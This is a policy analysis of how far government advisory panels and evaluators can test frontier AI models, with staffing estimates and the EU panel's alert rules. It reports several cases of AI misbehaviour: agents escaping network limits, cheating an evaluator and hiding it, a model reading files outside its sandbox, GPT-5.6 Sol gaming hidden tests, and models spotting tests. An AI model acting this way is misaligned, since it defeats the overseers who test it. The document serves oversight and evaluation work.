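# Scientific advisory panels and the technical capacity to evaluate frontier AI models

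## The bodies that governments ask to judge AI models

A scientific advisory panel is a group of outside experts appointed by a government or an international organisation to assess the evidence on a technical question. Most members keep their ordinary jobs and give the panel a small part of their time. Governments have used such panels for decades in medicines, food and nuclear safety, and since 2023 they have begun to use them for artificial intelligence. They have also given the work to regulators, founded research institutes and hired specialist organisations. All of these bodies have to help judge whether an advanced AI model is dangerous.

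Governments worry most about frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. "General-purpose AI model" is the EU AI Act's term for a model that can perform many different tasks and that companies can build into many products, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The frontier has no fixed boundary. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, defines frontier AI by its capabilities and sets no threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to build it. An expert who serves a two-year term on a panel will probably see the models under study change several times.

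Evaluating a model means collecting evidence about what it can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold, and then judging how much risk remains. Evaluators might give it virology problems, let it attack a practice computer network, or pay people to try to get past its refusals. The result depends heavily on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. A low score may only mean that the evaluators didn't do enough elicitation. Evaluation also continues after release. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice accept, in its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), that it is part of a model's entire life cycle.

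### Why governments want someone else to check

Developers already test their own models. In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body of 40 experts, wrote that the companies under evaluation largely design the evaluation methods themselves, and that government experts mostly receive the test data developers choose to share. Without independent assessment like that for medicines and aircraft, the panel wrote, assurance that AI is safe largely depends on "developer goodwill". Some leading developers hold back models that cross a risk threshold, but they set the thresholds themselves, and no outside body verifies them in a standard way.

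Even an honest developer's results can mislead. A model may have memorised the answers to a public test during training, or it may score so close to 100% that the test no longer separates a strong model from a stronger one. It may also recognise that it is being tested. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that testing before release had become harder over the previous year because models more often told test settings from real use and exploited loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Outside evaluators face all of these problems too, but they are free to choose the questions and have no product to sell.

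Few governments can currently evaluate frontier AI models themselves. Evaluation takes technical capacity, meaning people, working time, computing power, access, tools and secure facilities. According to the UN panel, most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to do it. Qiao and colleagues compared 24 countries and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical safety and evaluation. They used public information, so a country that tests models in secret would look weaker than it is. Still, governments seem to have found it easier to set up institutions than to staff them with people who can test models.

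### Five areas of risk

In the AI Act, a systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the most capable general-purpose models. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on these models, sorts such risks into five areas. It used them to divide up the work in the European Commission's *Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, a tender for outside contractors worth €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. A plain example of each:

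- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm (CBRN for short): someone with no scientific training follows a model's instructions and grows a dangerous virus.
- Cyber offence: a criminal group uses a model to find an unknown flaw in a hospital's network and to write the code that exploits it.
- Loss of control: an AI agent, which is a system that plans and acts with little supervision, breaks out of its test environment and hides what it is doing from the people in charge.
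- Harmful manipulation: a chatbot wins the trust of lonely users and deceives them into handing over their savings.
- Sociotechnical risks: so many voters get their news from a handful of models that one shared slant distorts an election.

Some of this is no longer hypothetical. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The loss-of-control example resembles events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, described below.

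According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the EU's code of practice must always assess the first four areas. The fifth, sociotechnical risks, is not on that compulsory list, although developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. The AI Office may therefore have less evidence from developers on sociotechnical risks than on the other four areas.

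### Four kinds of body

Part-time expert panels draw mainly on academics. The EU's scientific panel has 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office under Article 68 of the AI Act. The European Commission appoints them for renewable 24-month terms. A rapporteur, the member who leads one piece of the panel's work, can receive payment for it. The panel's main formal power is to send the AI Office a qualified alert, which is a warning about a model, and it cannot order a developer to do anything.

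Headcounts make such panels look larger than they are. A fairer unit is the full-time equivalent, which is one person's full-time work for a year, taken here as 220 working days. Sixty experts who each gave ten days a year would supply 600 days, or less than three full-time equivalents.

Regulators have permanent staff and legal powers. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, can ask a developer to reduce a risk or can restrict a model's availability. But much of a regulator's work is legal and administrative, and its staff reflect that, so it may still need someone else to test a model. The European Commission (2026) expects about 40 openings for contract staff in the AI Office during 2027, and it invited applications from lawyers, paralegals and operations specialists as well as technology specialists.

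National AI institutes employ full-time researchers to test AI models. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly CAISI and before that the US AI Safety Institute. AISI is a government research body, not a regulator, so another part of government has to act on its findings.

Private and nonprofit evaluators also test models full time, but they work on a given model only while they have an agreement with a government or developer, and that agreement sets their rights. FAR.AI, a nonprofit, leads the contractors covering CBRN risks for the AI Office. In *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, it promises adversarial testing and regular briefings on new models and incidents. Governments with national institutes may still need outside evaluators. DSIT, the British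 ministry that houses AISI, for example, notified suppliers that it was considering a £19.5 million agreement for outside evaluations and research.

Several governments can rely on the same specialists. SecureBio (2026), a member of FAR.AI's group, builds biological threat tests for the EU's AI Office and earlier won a contract for such tests from the US institute. EU and US findings that a model is safe may therefore not be independent if both relied on the same tester.

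### Panels that assess the published evidence

Some expert panels on AI summarise what researchers know about AI in general, while others help a regulator to judge a particular model. The tasks of the EU's scientific panel include helping to judge models, since it can send an alert about a named one. The UN panel and the *International AI Safety Report* only summarise research.

The UN General Assembly created its panel in August 2025 and appointed the members the following February. It chose them from more than 2,600 applicants, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, and no more than two members may share a nationality. Members serve for three years without pay, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*. Their mandate is to synthesise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. They publish an annual report for governments, and shorter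 thematic briefs when they think a subject needs one.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report about three months after its members first met. In that time they held a three-day session in person and more than 60 meetings online. At the launch on 1 July 2026, co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel laureate, told reporters that they had written the report in about a month and a half, according to the United Nations transcript. The *Preliminary Report* covers seven domains, from labour markets to child safety, and gives only a few pages to testing models. It also dated quickly. The panel reported that the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months. By November, Anthropic was reporting 74.2% for its newest model, with tools.

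A reporter at the launch asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to analyse models before their release. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel with Ressa, answered that recommendations would politicise the work and damage the panel's ability to provide scientific evidence. Avoiding recommendations is a reasonable way to keep 40 experts from rival countries working together, but it means the panel will not judge a new model for a government.

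The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI came closest to examining a specific case in September 2026, in its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations had got past network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. The brief draws on disclosures by the two companies, an investigation by the nonprofit evaluator METR, and wider research. The accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), uses "loss of control" for cases where people can no longer reliably steer, limit or shut down an autonomous AI system. The panel concluded that stopping this incident gave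 no assurance about more capable agents, but it did not predict a severe loss of control.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, think the panel misread the case. They argue that the agents did what their makers had built them to do, since a fixed goal and weakly enforced limits made harmful shortcuts the logical route. They blame the company and say liability law already offers a remedy. They also object to treating an agent's written reasoning as a record of its motives. The two sides partly agree, since the panel named neglected cybersecurity basics as the immediate lesson. The dispute over the agents' reasoning is harder to settle. Someone with the models and the logs could rerun the episode under different instructions and see what changed, but a panel whose mandate is to synthesise existing research has to rely on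 the investigation already done.

Critics made a similar point about the July report in Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*. The panel warns that developers conduct many of the safety assessments, yet its own statements about what AI can do rely heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. The criticism is fair, but the members probably had little else to use, since a summary of published evidence can only be as independent as that evidence.

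The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments started after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, has a narrower scope. Its second edition, published in February 2026, concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio chairs the group of more than 30 people who write the report. An Expert Advisory Panel, with members nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, reviews a draft and gives only technical feedback. The writers have full discretion over the content and, like the UN panel, make no policy recommendations.

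Bengio chairs the report, co-chairs the UN panel, and is one of the 60 members of the EU's scientific panel. This overlap need not suggest anything improper, but agreement among the three bodies should count for somewhat less than three separate opinions.

### Four ways to check a developer's claim

Suppose a developer reports that its new model gives a novice no real help in growing a dangerous virus. The least demanding check is document review, which means judging the developer's own reports and test results without running any tests. A good virologist could spot that the questions were too easy or that the developer had tried only simple prompts, but she could not find out what a harder test would have shown.

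Replication means running the developer's tests again to see whether the reported results hold. It can expose errors and lucky runs, but it doesn't make an easy test harder. To get a harder test, the government needs independent testing, which means designing and running new tests that the developer did not choose. Somebody has to write the virology tasks, do the elicitation and pay for the computing power, and the developer has to provide suitable access to the model.

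Embedded evaluation goes further still by placing outsiders inside the developer with access close to that of its staff, which can let them examine unreleased models and internal records. Some methods need at least part of that access. One example, from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, is a classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether the model is being honest. For closed models, outsiders may be able to check such a tool only if developers give trusted evaluators deeper access.

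The UN panel and the *International AI Safety Report* do something close to document review, covering a whole field at once. Part-time experts can clearly do this. A government that wants a panel to help judge a particular model also needs to know how much replication and independent testing the panel could do, and whether it could do any embedded evaluation.

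## What one model evaluation requires

An evaluation of one model for one kind of harm has nine steps. Evaluators choose the harm, build a threat model, write or adapt tests, obtain the model, elicit its full ability, run and grade the tests, set a human baseline, interpret the results and report them. They publish more about the time and cost of software tests than of tests in biology or manipulation, so estimates for biology and manipulation are rougher.

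### Before the model arrives

Choosing which harm to test for takes no computing power and probably only a few days, but it needs senior people because every later step depends on it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, begins with objectives and the choice of tests. UK AISI (2026) describes it as the first best-practice guidance from the network, whose members are nine countries and the EU. Government evaluators have an advantage at this step because, as UK AISI argued after its first year of testing, they are unusually well placed to build national security information into their tests.

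Next, the evaluators need a threat model, which is a step-by-step account of how someone, or the AI model itself, could cause the harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, distinguishes two chemical and biological threats. In the first, the model meaningfully helps a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon. In the second, which is more serious, it replaces the rare experts a group would need to develop a new one. These threats call for different tests. For the first, evaluators can check whether the model guides a novice correctly through a known procedure. For the second, Anthropic had the model design RNA sequences and predict which altered virus shells would still package their genetic material.

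Writing such tests well requires knowing both the biology and how language models behave. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice, evaluation teams should combine both kinds of knowledge. Suitable members might have a PhD or equivalent experience, have developed a well-regarded evaluation method, or have worked in the field for three years.

Evaluators can borrow some tests from Inspect Evals, UK AISI's free collection of more than 200, according to its *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. These tests suit a new body that wants to practise or compare models roughly, but because they are public, they are much less useful for determining whether a model is dangerous. For that, evaluators have to write their own tests and keep them private. In biology, the questions themselves can be hazardous, so the writers may need secure computers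 before testing begins.

Running the tests also requires computing infrastructure. AISI divides its own system into five layers: a framework for writing and scoring tests, sealed environments for untrusted code, a managed connection to the companies' models that records calls and controls costs, a platform where researchers work, and supercomputer-scale capacity for hosting the largest openly released models. The system took two years to build. AISI has now published its methods and some of the code, so another government should be able to build one faster. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, replaced its own testing framework with AISI's after a three-month trial.

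### From access to a score

A developer can supply the same model in several forms. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited written reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding tools. Evaluators who want to know what a model could do if misused need a version with few or no safeguards. But a score from a version without safeguards describes a model the public can't use, as The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out about Claude Fable 5. Testing with safeguards in place has a different limitation, because the results may go out of date as soon as the company adjusts those safeguards. A careful evaluator would want both scores and would record the date and model version for each.

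Elicitation has no natural end point. Under the EU code, evaluators should elicit at least as much capability from a model as the people who might misuse it could. Competent prompting may be enough to match amateurs, but matching a foreign intelligence service requires engineers who can build tools around the model and train it further, and perhaps a large computing budget. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* also recommends regular technical discussions with the company staff who have the most experience testing the model.

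METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an evaluation that typically takes at least one to two weeks, even though the tasks already exist. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes human experts if the model is expected to succeed at it half the time. Staff first connect to the model and learn how it behaves. They try it on a small set of practice tasks, choose a scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and lets it act step by step), and fix failures unrelated to its ability. Then they start six runs of every task in the main set, about 1,000 runs in all. In theory these take a day, but staff often have to restart them because the infrastructure breaks or the tasks need repair. METR checks for cheating with language models, keyword searches and human review, and several reviewers settle the scores of suspicious runs.

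The same runs can produce very different results depending on how evaluators score cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same scaffold. On one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests, and on another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, the model's time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the cheating runs gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these a robust measurement.

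Evaluators can calculate a model's time horizon only if people have done the same tasks. For most tasks, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. It takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the figure. Hiring these people gets expensive as tasks get longer. In a separate study, METR priced skilled work at $150 an hour, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*. At that rate, one attempt at a 16-hour task would cost $2,400, and three attempts at each of 20 such tasks would cost $144,000. Evaluators can reuse the human times for later models until the tasks become too easy.

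Long tasks also use more computing power. In the same study, METR let AI models spend up to $10,000 on a single problem, which was to speed up the training of a small language model. At that price, running each task in a 30-task test suite once would cost $300,000.

All of this has to happen somewhere the model can't escape. During outside testing of Claude Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed environment it was working in, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. A government that ran the same test on an ordinary office network would take a much bigger risk.

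### From a score to a decision

Although METR had three incompatible time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, it judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The judgement seems sensible, but part of the evidence in this independent evaluation came from the developer.

Anthropic has had similar trouble. In June 2026 it described its assessment of the biological risk from Claude Mythos 5 as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In September a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range the company associates with harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared too easy and used simulated people as targets. A part-time expert can help a great deal at this step, because a virologist who spends two days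 reading a model's answers may notice something a team of engineers would miss.

An evaluation also has to finish while someone can still act on its conclusion. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in 2025, and in that time it did not assess risks from misuse, CBRN capabilities or persuasion. The EU code treats about the same period, "at least 20 business days", as appropriate for most evaluations. Four weeks is too short to write a threat model, build private tests, hire people for a baseline and run the tests, so the first three have to be done beforehand.

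METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) are both dated 26 June 2026. OpenAI had shown the US government the models' capabilities before the launch and, at the government's request, first released them in preview to a small group of partners. A government that learns about a model early enough can evidently influence its release.

### A year's workload

Staffing depends on how often all this has to happen. A simple estimate multiplies the major releases in a year by the number of risk areas and by the person-days for each area, then divides by 220 working days:

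12 releases × 4 areas × 60 person-days = 2,880 person-days, or about 13 full-time equivalents.

All three inputs are assumptions. Twelve releases is a fairly low estimate, since METR added 15 models to its public list between 20 July 2025 and 8 May 2026 and named three more that it had not measured. A government could probably ignore some of those, though. GPT-5.6, a family of three models, counts here as one release. The four areas are those the EU code makes compulsory. Sixty person-days means three people working for 20 business days. The 20 days come from the code, but the team of three is a guess, because evaluators seldom publish their staff hours.

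The table changes one assumption at a time and gives the resulting total in full-time equivalents.

| Assumption | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major releases a year | 6 releases: 6.5 | 12 releases: 13.1 | 20 releases: 21.8 |
| Risk areas | 1 area: 3.3 | 4 areas: 13.1 | 5 areas: 16.4 |
| Person-days per area and release | 20 days: 4.4 | 60 days: 13.1 | 120 days: 26.2 |

One person could do the work in half a year if all three assumptions are set to their lowest values, but it would take about 55 people if all three are set to their highest.

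Even the central figure covers only the weeks when evaluators have a model to test. If each of the four areas also needs two people all year to write tests and organise human baselines, and the whole body needs four engineers to maintain its systems, the total rises by 12 to about 25, not counting managers, lawyers or security officers. The number of testers needed would also sometimes exceed the average. One release would occupy 12 testers for a month, and two in the same month would occupy 24. The chairs who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter wanted 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit, though a regulator's unit also does work other than testing.

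Screening could reduce the total. The EU code lets developers skip outside evaluation of a model that scores no higher on light tests than one already assessed, if they know of nothing else that makes it more dangerous. If a similar government screen halved the number of full evaluations, the testing would need 6.5 people instead of 13. But light tests may miss a new ability that makes a full evaluation necessary.

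### Why the work recurs

Models become too capable for existing tests to measure their progress. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking problems, when it had 30 tries at each. Anthropic wrote that "we can no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression", according to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*. Two of the five cyber tests Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 were newly added.

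METR has had to replace tests too. Its original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), so it had to build longer ones. By 8 May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Seven weeks later, two of the three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were far above that limit. Longer tasks usually need longer human baselines, so replacement tests tend to get more expensive.

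Anthropic's analysis also suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 could often distinguish a test from real use even when its written reasoning didn't show this. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the company that this wasn't distorting the results much yet, but he expected later models to recognise tests better and reveal it less. A few months later, METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. Evaluators therefore have to keep making their tests more like real use, and old results from obviously artificial tests deserve less trust than they once did.

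Evaluators also have to keep up with new versions. Anthropic published system cards for new models in June, on 24 July and on 1 September 2026. Reading the cards alone takes considerable time, since the June card ran to 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, and the September card to more than 200. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the September card, concentrates on what had changed because these documents now come out so often. METR tests models full time and still skips some releases for lack of capacity.

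A government could assess companies at intervals instead of evaluating each model when it is released. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored them. Two rounds a year at four companies would require eight assessments, fewer than the 12 releases assumed above, and would also cover models that the companies never release. But METR published its findings in May, about two months after the assessment period ended, so a government that relied only on such rounds could easily miss a dangerous release.

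### Judging a model that outperforms its evaluators

Some critics doubt that more staff would solve the problem. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that oversight assumes an overseer who can independently evaluate the system, and that this assumption weakens as the system becomes more capable than the overseer. Rost contrasts frontier models with COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. COMPAS does no better than untrained volunteers, and trade secrecy hides its workings, so forcing the company to disclose them would largely restore oversight. Frontier models can detect a test and change their behaviour, and Rost thinks even full access to a model's weights and training logs would not fix that.

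The argument is weaker for capabilities that leave a visible result. People who could not write a piece of attack code can still see that it broke into the practice network. Hidden software tests can check a program that would have taken the evaluators weeks to write. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on tasks that take skilled people many hours. Rost also offers the pattern only as a hypothesis, because a single author rated only six cases, and the cases with the most capable systems may simply have had weaker institutions.

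A capability gap weakens a finding that a model is safe more than a finding that it is dangerous. If evaluators get a model to do something dangerous, it hardly matters whether they could have done it themselves. If they fail, they may have missed a method that a better hacker or biologist would have tried, or the model may have held back. Hidden intentions are even harder to detect. METR wrote that an ordinary evaluation before release cannot establish whether a model has merely learned to evade the company's monitoring, because that requires deep access to internal systems. Rost's argument is therefore reasonable for misalignment and will probably get stronger, but it gives governments no reason to stop testing for cyber or biological capabilities now.

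Evaluators can use other models to help them. METR had AI agents attempt a hidden side task alongside their main one while another model reviewed their actions. Detection depended on the relative strength of the agent and the reviewer. A government that wants to use AI reviewers will probably need strong, recent ones.

### How much of the testing AI agents can do

A small group might suffice if agents can do most of the work, and there is good evidence for part of this. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents at AI companies completing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress is easy to check. In one test, agents recreated complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Much of the engineering in an evaluation is similar, because someone who connects a model to a scaffold, repairs a broken task or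 converts a test to a new format can quickly see whether it works.

AI systems, including agents, already do some of the evaluation. METR uses language models to flag suspicious runs. Anthropic uses an automated audit to look for misaligned behaviour and discusses the audit's possible blind spots. At least one government unit uses Hawk, METR's open-source platform for running tests at very large scale.

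The evidence that agents can do the steps that need judgement is weaker. METR found agents much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary, which are skills needed for threat modelling and attacks on safeguards. Agents had also made only small contributions to training a small language model faster, where human experts say most of their time goes into ideas that don't work. METR also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely overstepped their limits or deceived people to finish or appear to finish. An agent that builds a test may do the same, so a person has to check its work.

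People therefore still choose the harm, approve the threat model, supply the human baseline, settle disputed scores and decide what the results mean. If agents halved the testers' time, the central estimate for testers would fall from 13 full-time equivalents to 6.5, and the total including test writers and engineers would fall from about 25 to about 19. Agents might also reduce the number of test writers and engineers needed. For routine software testing, the saving could already be more than half, and anyone setting up a new body should budget for agents from the start. But a small group would spend most of its time on the hard judgements, so it would need more experienced people than a large one.

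### What would be enough

For document review, "enough" could mean that two qualified people in each risk area read the developer's evidence, including the transcripts behind the main results, and can tell the regulator which claims the evidence doesn't support. If each reader took five days per release, reviewing 12 releases a year in four areas would take 480 person-days, or a little over two full-time equivalents. Sixty part-time experts working ten days a year each would provide 600 days, which would be sufficient if they were available when reviews were needed.

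Replication requires staff who can run the developer's main tests on the same version of the model, repeat them enough times to tell a real difference from chance, and explain any gap between their results and the developer's. At 20 person-days per area, this work takes 4.4 full-time equivalents, plus engineers. The staff should also try other reasonable scoring rules. A team that used only METR's standard rule for GPT-5.6 Sol might well have got about 11 hours again without learning how much that result depended on how the rule treated cheating.

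Independent testing requires much more. The body needs a human baseline and private tests that include tasks the model still fails. It must elicit the model's capabilities as well as the attacker in its threat model could, and have results before the release decision. It must also be willing to report that a test was inconclusive. On the assumptions above, that takes about 25 people for four areas, or nine or ten for one. A government with ten suitable people would do better to test one area properly than four badly, and it should state openly which areas it has not tested.

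## The EU scientific panel and the office it advises

Independent testing in four risk areas would take about 25 full-time people. The EU's scientific panel has more than twice that many members, but they work part-time, and the rules limit what they can do without the AI Office.

### Tasks and working rules

Article 68 of the AI Act lists the panel's tasks. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), a guide to the law, members warn the AI Office about possible systemic risks, help it develop methods and benchmarks for evaluating models, and advise it on which models to classify as carrying systemic risk. Developers of models classified this way have extra duties, such as assessing and reducing the risks, reporting serious incidents and meeting cybersecurity requirements. National market surveillance authorities, which check products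 already on sale, can also ask for the panel's help, but they must go through the AI Office, which considers how much capacity the panel has left.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's working rules. It allows the Commission to appoint up to 60 members, and the Commission appointed all 60 for the first term. Members recommend a chair and a vice-chair, whom the Commission then appoints. They nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a co-author of the 24-country comparison described earlier, as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

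The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, jointly run the panel's secretariat. The secretariat proposes the panel's rules of procedure, must agree to the final version, and monitors whether members follow them. This is convenient for the panel's 60 busy members, but it gives the AI Office considerable influence over the body that is supposed to warn it.

For each task, the Commission may appoint one rapporteur and two contributors after consulting the chair. The Commission considers their expertise, availability, possible conflicts of interest and security concerns. Only these three can receive payment, and only if the AI Office requested the task. The other members get their travel expenses and, in some cases, subsistence. Members can't delegate their responsibilities, so a professor with a large laboratory can't pass a task to her researchers.

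Three people who each spent 20 days on a task would supply 60 person-days, which is the central estimate above for testing one model in one risk area. That estimate assumed full-time testers with a working test system, but a panel member might have only 20 days a year for the panel, and the regulation provides no test system.

### How a qualified alert works

Members can start preparing a qualified alert at any time, without waiting for the AI Office to ask for their opinion. For example, three members could start one after reading new research suggesting that a widely used model gives novices much better laboratory guidance than its developer reported.

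Legally, they need reason to suspect either that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, which is probably the ground they would use here, or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if the developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic calculations, to train it. The Commission can also classify a smaller model this way, taking account of factors such as its number of registered users. The second ground lets the panel flag a model that is not yet subject to the stricter rules.

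The members then write down the relevant facts, their reasons and the developer's contact details. A majority of the whole panel has to support the alert, which means 31 of 60 members even if only 40 take part. Part-time members could struggle to reach that number quickly. The panel's rules of procedure have to cover voting, including a silence procedure, in which a text normally passes unless someone objects by a deadline. If the panel can use that procedure for alerts, busy members will be less likely to delay them.

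The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on scientific panel of experts*, written when the rules were still in draft, recommended a simple majority. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, also wanted room for experts from outside Europe because expertise on advanced AI is scarce. The final rules reserve at least four-fifths of the seats, or 48 of 60, for nationals of EU countries, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Those members can therefore always reach a simple majority of 31 votes on their own.

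Once the vote has passed, the panel sends the alert through a secure interface, which it can also use to correct or withdraw the alert later. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide how to respond. It can request information from the developer, evaluate the model or ask for measures to reduce the risk. Before doing any of these, it has to inform the AI Board, where the member states sit. If it acts, the secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise on the measures. If it decides to do nothing, it closes the alert. The regulation requires the AI Office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's requests for information, but not when it closes an alert.

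The two weeks begin only when the alert is complete. Suppose the panel sends one on 1 March. The AI Office would normally have to decide by 15 March. If it asks for more evidence on 12 March and gets an answer on 22 March, the alert becomes complete only then, and the deadline moves to 5 April. The regulation sets no limit on how many times the AI Office can ask. Some requests will be reasonable, since an alert can have serious consequences for a company, but an office that was short of staff or wanted to avoid a dispute could also use requests to delay its decision.

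Even after a prompt decision, an evaluation would take several more weeks, and the public could keep using the model during that time unless the Commission restricted it. An alert therefore suits a risk that builds up over months better than it suits an emergency.

### Getting information from a developer

The panel can't demand documents from a developer itself. It has to ask the AI Office, in a procedure with more steps than an alert:

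1. A rapporteur writes a request. It has to show that he or she can't complete the task without the information and that the request covers no more than the task needs.
2. At least a third of the members, 20 of 60, authorise the rapporteur to send it.
3. The AI Office decides within two weeks whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. It can refuse, and it can delay this deadline by asking for more details, just as it can with an alert.
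4. If it agrees, the Commission can send the developer a formal request.
5. When the answer arrives, the rapporteur promises to use it only for the stated purpose and explains how he or she will keep it confidential. The AI Office can still refuse access at this point if it foresees a security risk.
6. The rapporteur and the two contributors get access for a limited time.

The need to protect secrets justifies most of these steps. Test results on biological weapons could help an attacker, and developers would be less willing to write frank internal reports if 60 people could read them. But the restrictions make it harder for the panel to use what it learns. If three members find something alarming in a developer's files and propose an alert, at least 28 of the 31 members who have to vote for it will not have seen the files. They will have to trust their colleagues or rely on public evidence.

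Members who start an alert on their own initiative may also have trouble getting information, because only a rapporteur can request it and the European Commission appoints the rapporteurs. The Commission evidently expected to appoint some for alerts, since its *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) provides for it, but the regulation doesn't require it to do so. If it declined, the members would probably have to write their alert from published evidence.

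The procedure covers "documentation or information" but not access to a model, so it allows document review but no testing. Document review could still be valuable. For example, a biologist on the panel could read the complete transcripts of a developer's tests and check whether graders had marked a dangerous answer as harmless.

Public hearings are an easier way for the panel to get some information. Three members can ask the chair to arrange a hearing with outside organisations, and the secretariat must publish the conclusions. The panel could use a hearing to question independent testers, or a developer willing to attend, without using the AI Office's power to request information.

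### How much time 60 members have

Nobody has published the number of days members are expected to work. Under the call for experts, members should attend meetings systematically, prepare for them, comment on documents and put in "the necessary effort" to complete their tasks. A reasonable assumption for senior people with other jobs is 10 to 20 days each per year. That would give the panel 600 to 1,200 days a year, or about three to five full-time equivalents.

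The table assumes that all 60 members attend four one-day meetings a year, which would use 240 days of this time.

| Days per member each year | Total days | Full-time equivalents | Days left after meetings | Full-time equivalents left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 600 | 2.7 | 360 | 1.6 |
| 15 | 900 | 4.1 | 660 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 1,200 | 5.5 | 960 | 4.4 |

If members worked ten days each, the time left after meetings would not quite cover the 480 person-days of document review estimated earlier. Fifteen or 20 days each would be enough, but the review would leave members less time for their other tasks, such as helping national authorities or advising on classification.

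In practice, the panel couldn't replicate developers' tests even if each of its 60 members worked 20 days. That would leave 960 days after meetings, which matches the earlier estimate for the work, but that estimate left out the engineers who keep a test system running. Sixty people with 16 free days each would also be much less useful for this work than four or five full-time testers. Each member would have to learn the system, and many would forget the details before they next used it. When a release came, those with the right skills might be teaching or travelling.

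The pay rule probably reduces the time further. Members might fit in a few unpaid days of reading, but a well-documented alert could take three members ten days each, and they receive nothing under the regulation if the AI Office didn't request the work. Paying members for a few days on alerts they initiate would cost little. Thirty days at €500 a day, for example, would cost €15,000, compared with the €9.08 million tender for outside contractors.

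### The AI Office's safety unit

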